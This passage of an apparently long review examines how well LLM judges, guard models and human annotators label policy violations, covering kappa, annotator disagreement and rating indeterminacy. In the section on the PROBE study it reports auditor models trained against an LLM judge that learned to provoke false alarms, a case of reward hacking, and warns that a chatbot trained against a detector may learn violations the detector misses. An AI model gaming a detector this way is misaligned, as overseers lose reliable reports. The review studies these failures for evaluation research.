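| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 46.0% | 55.7% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than always answering "compliant". Native scoring did best on the other two questions but matched only 65.3% of the policy labels, so a detector that reproduced the benchmark's verdicts perfectly would have disagreed with the annotators about policy in about a third of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy was 13 points ahead of gpt-4.1-mini on the request question but 8 points behind on the policy question.

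However, the policy labels are unreliable. The annotators' kappa on that question was 0.32, and it was 0.31 after they met, agreed on a narrower criterion and relabelled the episodes. Im therefore declines to rank the evaluators on policy, and most of the differences in that column are within the margin of error. Always answering "compliant" is also an odd baseline, since it catches no violations, and the company's guard model fell short of it too.

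Missing information explains some of the judges' errors, but probably not most of them. With the policy in the prompt, gpt-4.1-mini was still too lenient and passed all 11 forbidden changes, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol became far too strict and failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Even the direction of a judge's errors may therefore not carry over from one configuration to another.

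### Training against a detector's errors

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, accidentally made the carry-over problem worse, then measured it. They trained language models as auditors, which pose as customers and try to get a flight-booking agent to break its rules. Code could check 16 of the agent's 20 policies. The other four seemed to need interpretation: to mention upgrades, suggest a return flight, get explicit confirmation before changing anything, and never reveal internal price codes. An LLM judge helped to score these four during training. When asked again about 50 conversations, the judge had given the same label more than 90% of the time, but this showed only that its labels were consistent.

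Two annotators later labelled 208 instances of the four policies. They disagreed on one, for a kappa of 0.985. On the other 207, the judge matched them only 39.6% of the time.

| | Annotators: violation | Annotators: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge's sensitivity was 90%, but its specificity was only 27%, which gives a J of 0.17. Its precision ranged from 65% on upgrades to zero on confirmation, one of the policies the researchers rated most critical. Missing information probably doesn't explain these errors, since the judge received the policy, the relevant part of the conversation and evidence from the agent's tools.

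The auditors earned a reward for each violation the scoring system reported, real or not. An auditor rewarded for flags from the company's guard model would get about three quarters of its reward from false alarms. If false alarms are easier to provoke than real violations, training will increase their share further. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The model gets better at producing whatever the detector scores highly, including behavior the detector wrongly flags.

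This seems to have happened with one of the training methods, GRPO, which reinforces messages in proportion to how far they score above others in the same group. During training, the number of confirmation violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302. A program that checks for changes made without prior confirmation found none of them. In the final evaluation, the agent facing the GRPO-trained auditor ran 461 searches and made only nine bookings or holds, so there was very little for a customer to confirm. The researchers saw no such rise with DPO, which learns only from which candidate messages scored best and worst.

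The error changed the study's conclusions only slightly. When the researchers rescored everything with code, the share of policies on which the best auditors had found a violation fell from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of methods did not change. But they could see what had gone wrong because the confirmation policy turned out to be checkable with code, and without that check the 302 reported violations would have looked like a successful audit.

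When a company trains its chatbot to avoid a detector's flags, the chatbot may learn to comply or to commit violations that the detector misses. The flag rate falls in both cases. An error rate measured before such training may therefore be wrong afterwards, even for the norm on which it was measured.

Both annotators were authors of the study, so their near-perfect agreement may partly reflect a shared understanding of policies they had written. For three of the four policies, the code that replaced the judge searches replies for text patterns, so it may miss violations in unexpected wording. Some of the labelled conversations may also have come from auditors that had already learned to provoke false alarms. If so, the judge would be more accurate on conversations with ordinary customers.

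### Where judges do well

Other studies report much more favourable results. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested web agents on versions of the same websites from different eras. Goals included finding how many sound bars a shop sells for under $150. For 229 of the 231 goals, a program could check the answer by matching text, numbers or lists. On attempts by a strong agent given step-by-step plans, the program and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed 99.87% of the time.

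The judge's task was easy because its prompt contained the correct answer. It only had to recognise equivalent answers, such as "2" and "Two". It also rejected only 11 of the agent's 768 attempts, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with this one 98.6% of the time. The judge and the program can therefore be compared on about a dozen failures at most. In a separate, more informative check on 200 random attempts, the judge agreed with people 98.5% of the time, which Ishmam and Marino attribute to how little ambiguity the tasks contain.

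Judges can also do well without an answer key. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 5 rate responses from 1 to 7 to measure how much quality language models lose when people make them cheaper to run. A program separately checked the answers to 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. The judge's ratings averaged 6.07 for responses the program found correct and 2.45 for those it found wrong. The judge rated no wrong response 6 or higher, in this test or in a repeat on a second model, even though some of the degraded models wrote fluent solutions with wrong numbers.

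Kaplan concludes from this that the judge is valid, and also uses it to rate explanatory prose in English and Chinese. This infers that the judge's accuracy on checkable answers carries over to prose. A judge can catch a wrong number by reworking the problem, but no similar procedure exists for a misleading explanation. Kaplan acknowledges that the prose has no objective check, so the judge's validity there rests on its consistency and its agreement with judges from other model families.

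*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts from a judge and from code with people's verdicts on 120 tasks in desktop software. The code matched people on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The gap was smaller on the individual items that make up a task, where the code agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Many of the judge's errors arose because it worked from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, while the code read the state of the application directly. For example, if an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost right, but the error is plain in the file.

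Code's lead over the judge was smaller before Wei and colleagues repaired their checkers. Before the comparison, they used an LLM's verdicts on 450 trial tasks to find faults in the checkers. They traced 76 disagreements to errors in the code and repaired 68 of them. On the same 120 tasks, the repairs raised the code's agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people on 95 of those tasks, or 79.2%.

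### What separates the good cases from the bad

High agreement is easiest to explain when the judge has all the information it needs. Ishmam and Marino's judge had the correct answer, and Kaplan's judge could recompute it. The judge in OpenComputer often lacked the relevant evidence, and Im's judge had to decide whether the agent was allowed to do what the customer wanted.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used a checkable rule to stand in for a broader norm, that AI agents should base their answers to software questions on files they have read. Their program extracted names, file paths and numbers from an answer and checked that each one appeared in the output of the agent's tools. An LLM judge read the same output and decided whether it supported every claim. A program like this would accept the answer "`parse_date` is in `utils.py`" if the agent had seen both names, even if the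 function were in another file.

The program accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted only 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 answers, but with a kappa of 0.09. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the judge treats the program's rule as necessary but not sufficient. The percentages don't fit that explanation well, because they imply that both accepted only about 2.5% of answers, so the program rejected roughly three fifths of the answers the judge accepted.

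The program is also known to err by accepting any refusal that names nothing, because such a refusal gives it nothing to look up. When the researchers told the agents to answer from the evidence or refuse, most of the increase in accepted answers came from refusals. Low agreement with the program therefore doesn't establish that the judge was wrong, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

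The comparisons look like this side by side. The kappas for Ishmam and Marino and for Im are calculated from the reported counts.

| Study | What the judge received | Compared with | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and Marino | The correct answer and the agent's answer | Code | 99.87% | 0.95 at best |
| Wei and colleagues | Action record and screenshots | People | 79.2% | – |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Full record of tool use | Code | 77.6% | 0.09 |
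| Im | Transcript without the policy | Code | 56.2% | 0.07 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Policy, conversation and tool evidence | People | 39.6% | 0.08 |

The judge in the last row had the policy and the evidence, and two people applying the same policies almost always agreed, yet the judge did little better than chance. Adequate information and a clear norm therefore don't guarantee a good judge. The studies also used different judge models, so some of the variation between rows may come from the models rather than the norms.

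### The part without a checker

A study that compares a detector with a program can only include norms that have a program. Suppose a policy resembles Kruthof's research briefs, in which 44% of the constraints contained a number that code could test, and suppose a detector is right in 98% of its verdicts on those. If each constraint comes up equally often, its overall accuracy is

0.44 × 0.98 + 0.56 × (accuracy on the rest)

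The unknown term can be anything from 0 to 1, so overall accuracy is between 43% and 99%. Testing ten times as many checkable cases would make the 98% estimate more precise, but it would hardly narrow that range.

Estimating a detector's accuracy on norms that code cannot check from its accuracy on those it can requires an assumption about how errors on the two kinds are related, and there are reasons to doubt that they are similar. Many norms lack a checker because applying them takes interpretation, which is also a likely source of detector errors. Benchmark builders tend to remove such cases. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because code could not fully check them. Ishmam and Marino left two subjective goals to the judge alone, so the judge cannot be compared with a program on the only goals where it was needed.

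The detector may do just as well or better on norms that code cannot check. In OpenComputer, code struggled to check whether an arrow in a diagram connected two particular boxes, and a judge that looks at the picture may well do better. A language model that miscounts the characters in a reply may still be good at noticing that the reply is rude. Poor results on checkable rules are a reason to doubt the detector, but they don't show how well it will do on other norms.

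Such tests are still worth running because they can expose gross faults with little effort. Comparing Im's judge with the answer key was enough to show that the judge passed almost everything, and a few lines of code would have shown that the judge in PROBE was reporting unconfirmed changes that never took place. But even a perfect score on phone numbers would not give the company an error rate for harmful advice. For that it needs evidence about harmful advice itself, which usually comes from people. Im used human annotators, and so did Mishra and colleagues. In both studies the annotators applied airline policies for at least part of the data, but their kappa on policy compliance was 0.31 in one study and 0.985 in the other.

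## What do human labels establish when the labellers disagree?

A low kappa shows that two annotators disagree but not why, and what their labels are worth depends on the reason. Suppose the company pays two people to read a conversation in which a customer asks the chatbot how much of a painkiller to take. One of them calls the chatbot's advice harmful and the other doesn't. At least four things could have happened:

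- One of them slipped, for example by misreading the dose.
- The instructions were unclear. They didn't say whether correct advice counts as harmful if it leaves out the usual warning.
- Context was missing. Neither annotator knew whether the customer had liver disease, and they made different assumptions.
- The annotators hold different norms. One thinks a chatbot should never give doses, while the other thinks adults are entitled to the information.

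If two labellers disagree because one made a careless mistake, that person's label is wrong. If the instructions were unclear, they may have answered different questions, and both may have answered correctly. If they hold different norms, learning more about the conversation will not make them agree. One label from each person is not enough to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it | Remedy |
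|---|---|---|
| Slip | The same person answers differently on seeing the case again | Collect more labels per case |
| Unclear instructions | Disagreement falls when new annotators get clearer instructions | Rewrite the instructions |
| Missing context | Disagreement falls when annotators get the missing facts | Supply the facts, or allow "can't tell" |
| Different norms | Each person's answers are stable, and disagreement survives better instructions and more context | Decide whose norm applies |

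Im's two annotators agreed no better after settling on a narrower criterion for policy compliance, which suggests that vague wording was not their only problem. Knowing which part of the policy each label rested on would have helped. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record this for every case, since it is normally lost. If two annotators cite different clauses, each may have overlooked the other's clause, but if they cite the same clause and reach opposite verdicts, they must disagree about its meaning or the facts.

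### A rater who misread the rubric

Even under a clear rule, a human label can be wrong. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studies whether AI coding agents do more than the user wants. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and an LLM judge flags the agent if it edits, creates or deletes a file while answering. To check the judge, one person labelled ten of these conversations without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The person had not counted such edits, but the rubric makes no exception for them, so Lim and Neo concluded that the judge was right.

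If the human labels are taken at face value, the judge's precision is 55%. Under the rubric, though, the judge was right in all three disputed cases. Lim and Neo traced only the disagreements, so they would have missed any mistake that the person and the judge shared. The person's reading was also sensible, because adding a comment to a file is hardly the reckless behaviour that the study set out to find. The rubric determines what the label should have been, but whether it defines overeagerness well is a separate question.

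In another scenario, the same person marked two conversations "can't tell" because the transcripts contained too little evidence. Without that option, the comparison would have included two guesses as if they were judgments.

### Three psychiatrists

Experts should agree if labellers disagree only because they are careless or untrained. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then each rated the same 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply states the limits of an AI.

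Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. The values ran from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The raters also disagreed somewhat more on the more dangerous topics. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

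On boundaries, Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Random slips don't produce a pattern this regular, and interviews revealed the reason for it. C gave a high score only if the reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks: A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about keeping the person engaged, and C stressed cultural context. They doubt that longer discussion would help, because reaching agreement would require at least one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible philosophy.

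This is good evidence that the labellers consistently draw the boundary in different places, but unclear instructions could account for much of the difference. A rubric line saying whether a reply must include an explicit disclaimer would probably have brought the scores together, even if A and C still disagreed about whether the rule was wise.

The case is weaker for the other factors. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell how many of the differences were slips. The intraclass correlation also falls when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another, even if all three would rank the replies in the same order. The study describes 5 on its harm scales as the best score in one place and as the most harm in another. C averaged more than 4.7 on both harm factors, so C saw either the least danger in the replies or the most, and the most would fit C's strictness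 elsewhere.

Missing context also played a part. Psychiatrist B pointed out that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The company's annotators have the same difficulty with the painkiller example.

### DICES and the policies behind the labels

Three raters are too few to show whether disagreement follows differences between groups of people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a large, demographically diverse set of people. One part covers 990 conversations, with 173 raters from the United States and India. Another covers 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people.

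*SimBench* (2025) reproduces the question from the larger part of DICES, which asks whether the rater perceives the chatbot's last reply as unsafe for any reason. In one conversation, a user says that all is well, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." It is hard to say what a correct answer would be. According to Jafari and colleagues, the raters' demographic characteristics systematically predicted disagreement in DICES. Rating mistakes alone would not explain that pattern. Later datasets have extended the approach to generated images and, in *PluriHarms* (2026), to a wider range of rater traits.

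A correlation with age or education still doesn't reveal what the raters were reacting to. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to recover this from the labels alone, partly because people's explanations of their own decisions are often unreliable. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists safety-related concepts that occur in the texts, such as ammunition. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483.
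2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text.
3. For each rater, a simple model learns to predict the label "unsafe" from the concepts. One version adds up weights, and the other learns rules such as "unsafe if these two concepts occur together". Both treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it.
4. The researchers compare two raters' models to find the concepts or rules that only one of them uses.

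They first tried this on two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, with five LLMs as annotators. Any two LLMs disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts. The simple models predicted an LLM's labels on new texts with 71–83% accuracy, but the rule-based version caught only 47–78% of the texts that the LLM had called unsafe, so these models only roughly describe an LLM's policy. In a test with a known answer, the researchers told one annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models showed exactly that difference.

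Oesterling and colleagues then fitted a model to each of the 123 people in the smaller part of DICES and compared each model with one fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people had flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. The researchers count this as a misunderstanding, since the task was to judge only the reply. Others had flagged replies that changed the subject instead of objecting, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these labels to an ambiguous policy, which didn't say whether such replies were acceptable.

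Some disagreements tracked the raters' age or education. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat, the chatbot answered kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college education flagged a suggestion of tea for a cough, while those with less education considered it safe.

Labels can reveal what a rater reacts to, but they are weaker evidence of why. Someone who flags a friendly reply to a racist remark may have judged the remark instead of the reply, or may think that a friendly response to racism is harmful. Both would produce the same labels and therefore the same fitted model. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in values. The same is true of misunderstandings. A direct test would be to remind these raters to judge only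 the reply and see whose labels change.

### How the question changes the label

Some apparent disagreement between people depends on what the researcher asked them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Additional instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
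|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The researchers call the first approach *descriptive*, because it surveys what people believe, and the last *prescriptive*, because it has people apply someone else's written belief. A short definition made no difference, and annotators who got one seem to have relied on their own views. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, though they presumably didn't change what anyone considers hateful. Descriptive labels are therefore evidence about how people react to a post, while prescriptive labels are evidence about whether it breaks a particular policy, so a company needs prescriptive labels to check whether its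 detector applies its policy.

Even with a fixed rule, labels depend on whether people judge the facts or the violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of people said which features were present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three. Another group read the code and said whether the item violated it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled each item.

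The answers of people who judged facts yielded more violations under all four codes, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 37.8% of the meals, the two groups' answers differed significantly.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The difference persisted when the people judging facts learned what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office. It also persisted when the researchers asked about compliance instead of violation or changed the order of the questions. Some of the gap could be arithmetic, because one stray "yes" among three features is enough for a violation. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations. The researchers suggest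 that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt somebody, so they describe a borderline skirt as short but don't judge it short enough to break the dress code.

Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts on violations, and raised more false alarms, than those trained on labels about violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. On the comments, switching a small model to labels about violations improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from replacing it with a larger model.

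A detector that finds facts and then combines them in code, as the checks in Rhodes's COVER do, could therefore match what people report on every fact and still judge more harshly than the same people would. It is less clear whether that makes the detector wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdict as correct because they aim to reproduce human judgment, but they leave open which way of judging is better.

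The label "harmful" also depends on who might suffer the harm. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. The ratings for others were consistently higher. In their 5,372 written comments, the raters also mentioned things that the safety categories left out, such as distorted faces, or red paint that looked like blood.

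### Noise or information?

Researchers have long debated whether to remove disagreement or preserve it. On one view, each case has a correct label and disagreement is noise that hides it. The remedy is to write better guidelines, train the annotators and take a majority vote. The best evidence for this view is the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The misread rubric in Lim and Neo's audit and the DICES raters who seem to have judged the wrong message also support it. The problem extends beyond contested norms. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) points out that even standard test sets, whose labels researchers often take to be correct, contain errors that can destabilise benchmarks.

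On the other view, disagreement is information. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, call trying to minimise it a gross oversimplification, because disagreement can come from the data and the context as well as from the annotator. A majority vote discards the split between raters, so a reply that 60 call safe and 40 call unsafe gets the same label as one that all 100 call safe. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had flagged some replies that the overall majority had passed, for reasons the researchers' models could pick up. A detector trained on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups objected.

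Forcing people to agree can also make the labels worse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by how violent they were. Their categories produced high agreement between annotators, but grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. People who know a set of rules well can still disagree about how to apply them. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which the moderators of a popular Reddit forum reached a kappa of only 0.46.

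Those who want to reduce disagreement can reply that a platform must either remove a post or leave it up. Röttger and colleagues add that detailed guidelines at least make the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. A vote among annotators who each follow their own views also produces a single standard, but nobody chose that standard or wrote it down. The reply is strong when the norm is somebody's written policy. It doesn't help when the norm is supposed to reflect what people in general find offensive, where a scoring rule that keeps several verdicts makes more sense.

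Kraus and Kroll propose sorting tasks by how subjective they are. They treat disagreement as error when the task is to count how often a name occurs in a document, but as worth keeping when the task is to identify sexist language. In their case study, they had to choose between two classifiers that block unsuitable questions to a company's AI assistant. One flagged 87 of 7,795 test questions and the other 1,052, with a kappa of 0.09 between them. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged and asked 80 people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. Most answers leaned towards yes, so they preferred the stricter classifier. But they had asked people to describe the test questions, not whether the assistant should refuse them, and Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments show that people can answer these two kinds of question differently.

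The norm against harmful advice involves both a question of fact and a question of policy. Whether a dose is dangerous is a question of fact, so a pharmacist's label should outweigh any number of votes. Whether the chatbot should discuss doses at all is for the company to decide. Its customers' views are relevant, but the company can't settle the question by counting labels. If annotators give a single label for "harmful", their answers to the two questions can't be separated.

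### The ceiling on a detector's score

Disagreement also limits the score that any detector can be shown to reach. Suppose ten people label each of 100 conversations. They are unanimous on 60, and on the other 40 they split seven to three. A detector gives one verdict per conversation, so the best it can do is to side with the majority every time. It then matches

0.60 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88

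of the individual labels. No detector can get above 88%, not even one that knows the truth about every conversation. If the company scored the same detector against the majority labels, it would get 100%, and the disagreement would vanish from the result.

Some of the minority labels may be slips, though, and Gordon and colleagues show how to allow for these by asking the same people twice. Suppose that a rater has a stable view of each case but departs from it with probability *p*. Two answers from the same rater differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the share of repeated answers that differ is

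r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If raters change 18% of their answers on the contested conversations, *p* is 0.1. The share *s* of raters whose stable view is the majority view then follows from the observed 70%:

0.70 = s × 0.9 + (1 − s) × 0.1, so s = 0.75

If no labeller slips on the unanimous conversations, the ceiling rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 90%. Slips therefore explain 2 of the 12 missing percentage points, and stable disagreement explains the other 10.

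Gordon and colleagues applied this to a popular dataset of toxic comments. Models reach a ROC AUC of 0.95 on it, which is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (guessing scores 0.5). A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would score a perfect 1.0 in the usual way, but only 0.73 against the raters' stable individual views. The adjustment made little difference for tasks like recognising objects in pictures. The 0.73 means that many people would object to whatever verdict a classifier gave, not that toxicity classifiers make more mistakes than their developers thought.

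Asking labellers the same question twice identifies only slips. A labeller who consistently misreads a rubric will give the same wrong answer both times, and the method will count this as a genuine difference of opinion. Labellers who remember their first answer will also make slips look rarer than they are.

A detector can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between two raters is not a ceiling, though people often treat it as one. In the example, two of the ten raters, picked at random, agree on 53% of the contested conversations and 81% of all conversations, whereas the best detector agrees with a random rater 88% of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows the same effect in simulations. Two artificial annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58, while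 a model trained on their noisy labels agreed with them at 0.67, because training averages out some of the noise. The advantage disappeared when the model lacked enough of the information that the annotators used. A detector that agrees with people more than they agree with each other has therefore not necessarily surpassed human judgment, and may still have room to improve.

The ceiling can be high overall but much lower for violations. Gordon and colleagues describe a study of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the coders were unanimous on only 1.3%, so they disagreed about roughly three quarters of the tweets that a majority considered hateful. If people disagree about harmful advice in a similar way, a detector could match nearly all the labels on the company's 10,000 conversations, and people could still dispute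 most of its flags. The standard formulas for correcting a detector's count with a small labelled sample don't solve this, because they treat the human labels as true.

Where a true answer exists, the ceiling applies only to the measured score, so a detector can be more accurate than its score suggests. If seven of the ten raters wrongly think the painkiller dose is safe, a detector that correctly flags the advice will score worse than one that misses it. Hiring more raters with the same knowledge won't help.

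## How should a detector be scored when more than one verdict is reasonable?

One person can also find more than one verdict reasonable. Someone who reads the chatbot's advice about painkillers may think the missing warning makes it harmful on a strict reading of the policy but not on a looser one. If the form offers only "violation" and "no violation", that person has to pick one, and their label looks the same as one from somebody who had no doubt.

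*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could consider more than one verdict correct. It contrasts collecting labels by *forced choice*, where the rater gives one verdict, with collecting a *response set*, which contains every verdict the rater finds reasonable. A yes-or-no norm has three possible response sets: only "violation", only "no violation", or both.

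### How a view becomes a label

Guerdan and colleagues model a forced-choice label as the result of three steps:

1. The rater has a stable response set, meaning the verdicts they would consistently accept if they worked carefully.
2. The rater may make a mistake, such as overlooking one reading of the policy, and end up with a different set.
3. If the set contains more than one verdict, the rater picks one of them, perhaps out of a habit of leaning one way.

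In symbols, O = F(Eθ). Here θ lists the share of raters with each stable response set, and E gives the probability that a mistake turns one set into another. F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each verdict, and O is the resulting share of labels for each verdict. The researcher usually sees only O.

Suppose that for one conversation 20% of raters accept only "violation", 30% accept only "no violation", and 50% accept either. Leave mistakes aside for now, and let *f* be the share of the undecided half who pick "violation" when they have to choose:

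share labelling it a violation = 0.20 + 0.50 × *f*

Suppose 20% of raters accept only "violation", 30% accept only "no violation", and 50% find either verdict reasonable but must pick one. Let *f* be the fraction of this last group that picks "violation". If they all do, 70% of raters vote for "violation". If none do, 80% vote against it. The majority changes sides at *f* = 0.6, so the reference label can depend on how these raters break ties, even when nobody's opinion of the conversation has changed.

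Mistakes shift the result further. If a tenth of the undecided raters overlook the looser reading, 25% accept only "violation" and 45% accept either verdict. With *f* at 0.5, the share of "violation" labels rises from 45% to 47.5%.

The labels alone don't show which verdicts each rater considers reasonable. A 45% share could come from the conversation above, which 70% of raters could reasonably call a violation, or from one where 45% accept only "violation" and 55% accept only "no violation". Hiring more raters would make the 45% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish these cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, with one option for each possible set. Here it would be enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

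### Hard and soft aggregation

Several people's ratings of a conversation then have to be combined. *Soft* aggregation keeps the share of raters who chose each verdict, while *hard* aggregation records only which verdicts have a share above some cut-off. The table applies both to the example, assuming that all the undecided raters pick "no violation" when forced to choose one verdict.

| Labels collected | Aggregation | Result |
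|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Hard: the majority verdict | "No violation" |
| Forced choice | Soft: the share choosing each verdict | 20% "violation", 80% "no violation" |
| Response sets | Hard: every verdict that at least half accept | Both verdicts |
| Response sets | Soft: the share accepting each verdict | 70% "violation", 80% "no violation" |

The last row adds up to more than 100% because undecided raters count towards both verdicts. If they all leaned the other way, this would change the forced-choice rows but not the response-set rows.

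Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing soft response sets. They prompt an LLM judge to select every option that could reasonably apply, run it several times on each item, and compare the share of runs that include each option with the human share. If the judge includes "violation" in 60% of its runs and "no violation" in 90%, and each share differs from the human share by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01. A guard model that outputs only a verdict can't be scored this way, but its verdicts can still be compared with those that the human response sets imply.

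### Filtering and counting

The company uses its detector for two jobs, blocking individual conversations and estimating how common violations are. Both require a threshold τ, such that a conversation counts as a violation if at least a share τ of raters find that verdict reasonable. Each job then has its own score:

- *Decision consistency* is the share of conversations on which the detector's decision matches the one that the human response sets imply at τ.
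- *Prevalence bias* is the share of conversations that the detector counts as violations minus the share that the human response sets count as violations at τ.

Suppose the company tests three detectors on 1,000 conversations. Every rater accepts only "violation" for 100 of them and only "no violation" for 700. The other 200 are like the example, and the undecided raters all pick "no violation" when forced to choose one verdict. With τ at 0.5, the company wants to block 300 conversations, but only 100 have a majority label of "violation".

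| Detector | Conversations flagged | Agreement with majority labels | Decision consistency | Prevalence bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 clear violations | 100% | 80% | −20 points |
| B | 100 clear violations, 200 contested, 50 clearly compliant | 75% | 95% | +5 points |
| C | 100 clear violations, 100 contested, 100 clearly compliant | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Detector A matches the majority labels perfectly, but it lets through every contested conversation the company wants to block and reports a third of the true count. Detector B is the best filter. Detector C gives the right count because its errors cancel out, but it would be a poor filter.

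Raters who must choose one verdict will, barring mistakes, pick "violation" only if they find it reasonable. The share who pick it therefore can't exceed the share who find it reasonable, so at the same threshold, forced-choice labels can underestimate prevalence but not overestimate it.

### What the experiments found

In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In the opening example of the code's documentation, the best judge, o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice. Toxicity is the only one of the 11 tasks that resembles a norm of conduct. The others include judging whether a summary is coherent or whether one sentence follows from another.

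The existing datasets used in these experiments contain only forced choices, not response sets, so the researchers assumed that a fraction β of the raters who gave the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. If a share *p* chose "toxic", the share who find "toxic" reasonable is then *p* + β(1 − *p*). The researchers did not add "not toxic" to the response set of any rater who chose "toxic".

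An earlier version of the study tested five judges on the toxicity of online comments, and its results show how much the scoring depends on β. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed most with the majority labels. The table compares Sonnet's decision consistency with Mistral Small's at a threshold of 0.5.

| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
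| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

At β = 0.3, choosing Sonnet loses about 34% relative to choosing Mistral Small. At β = 0.2 or below, Sonnet is the right choice and forced choice does no harm.

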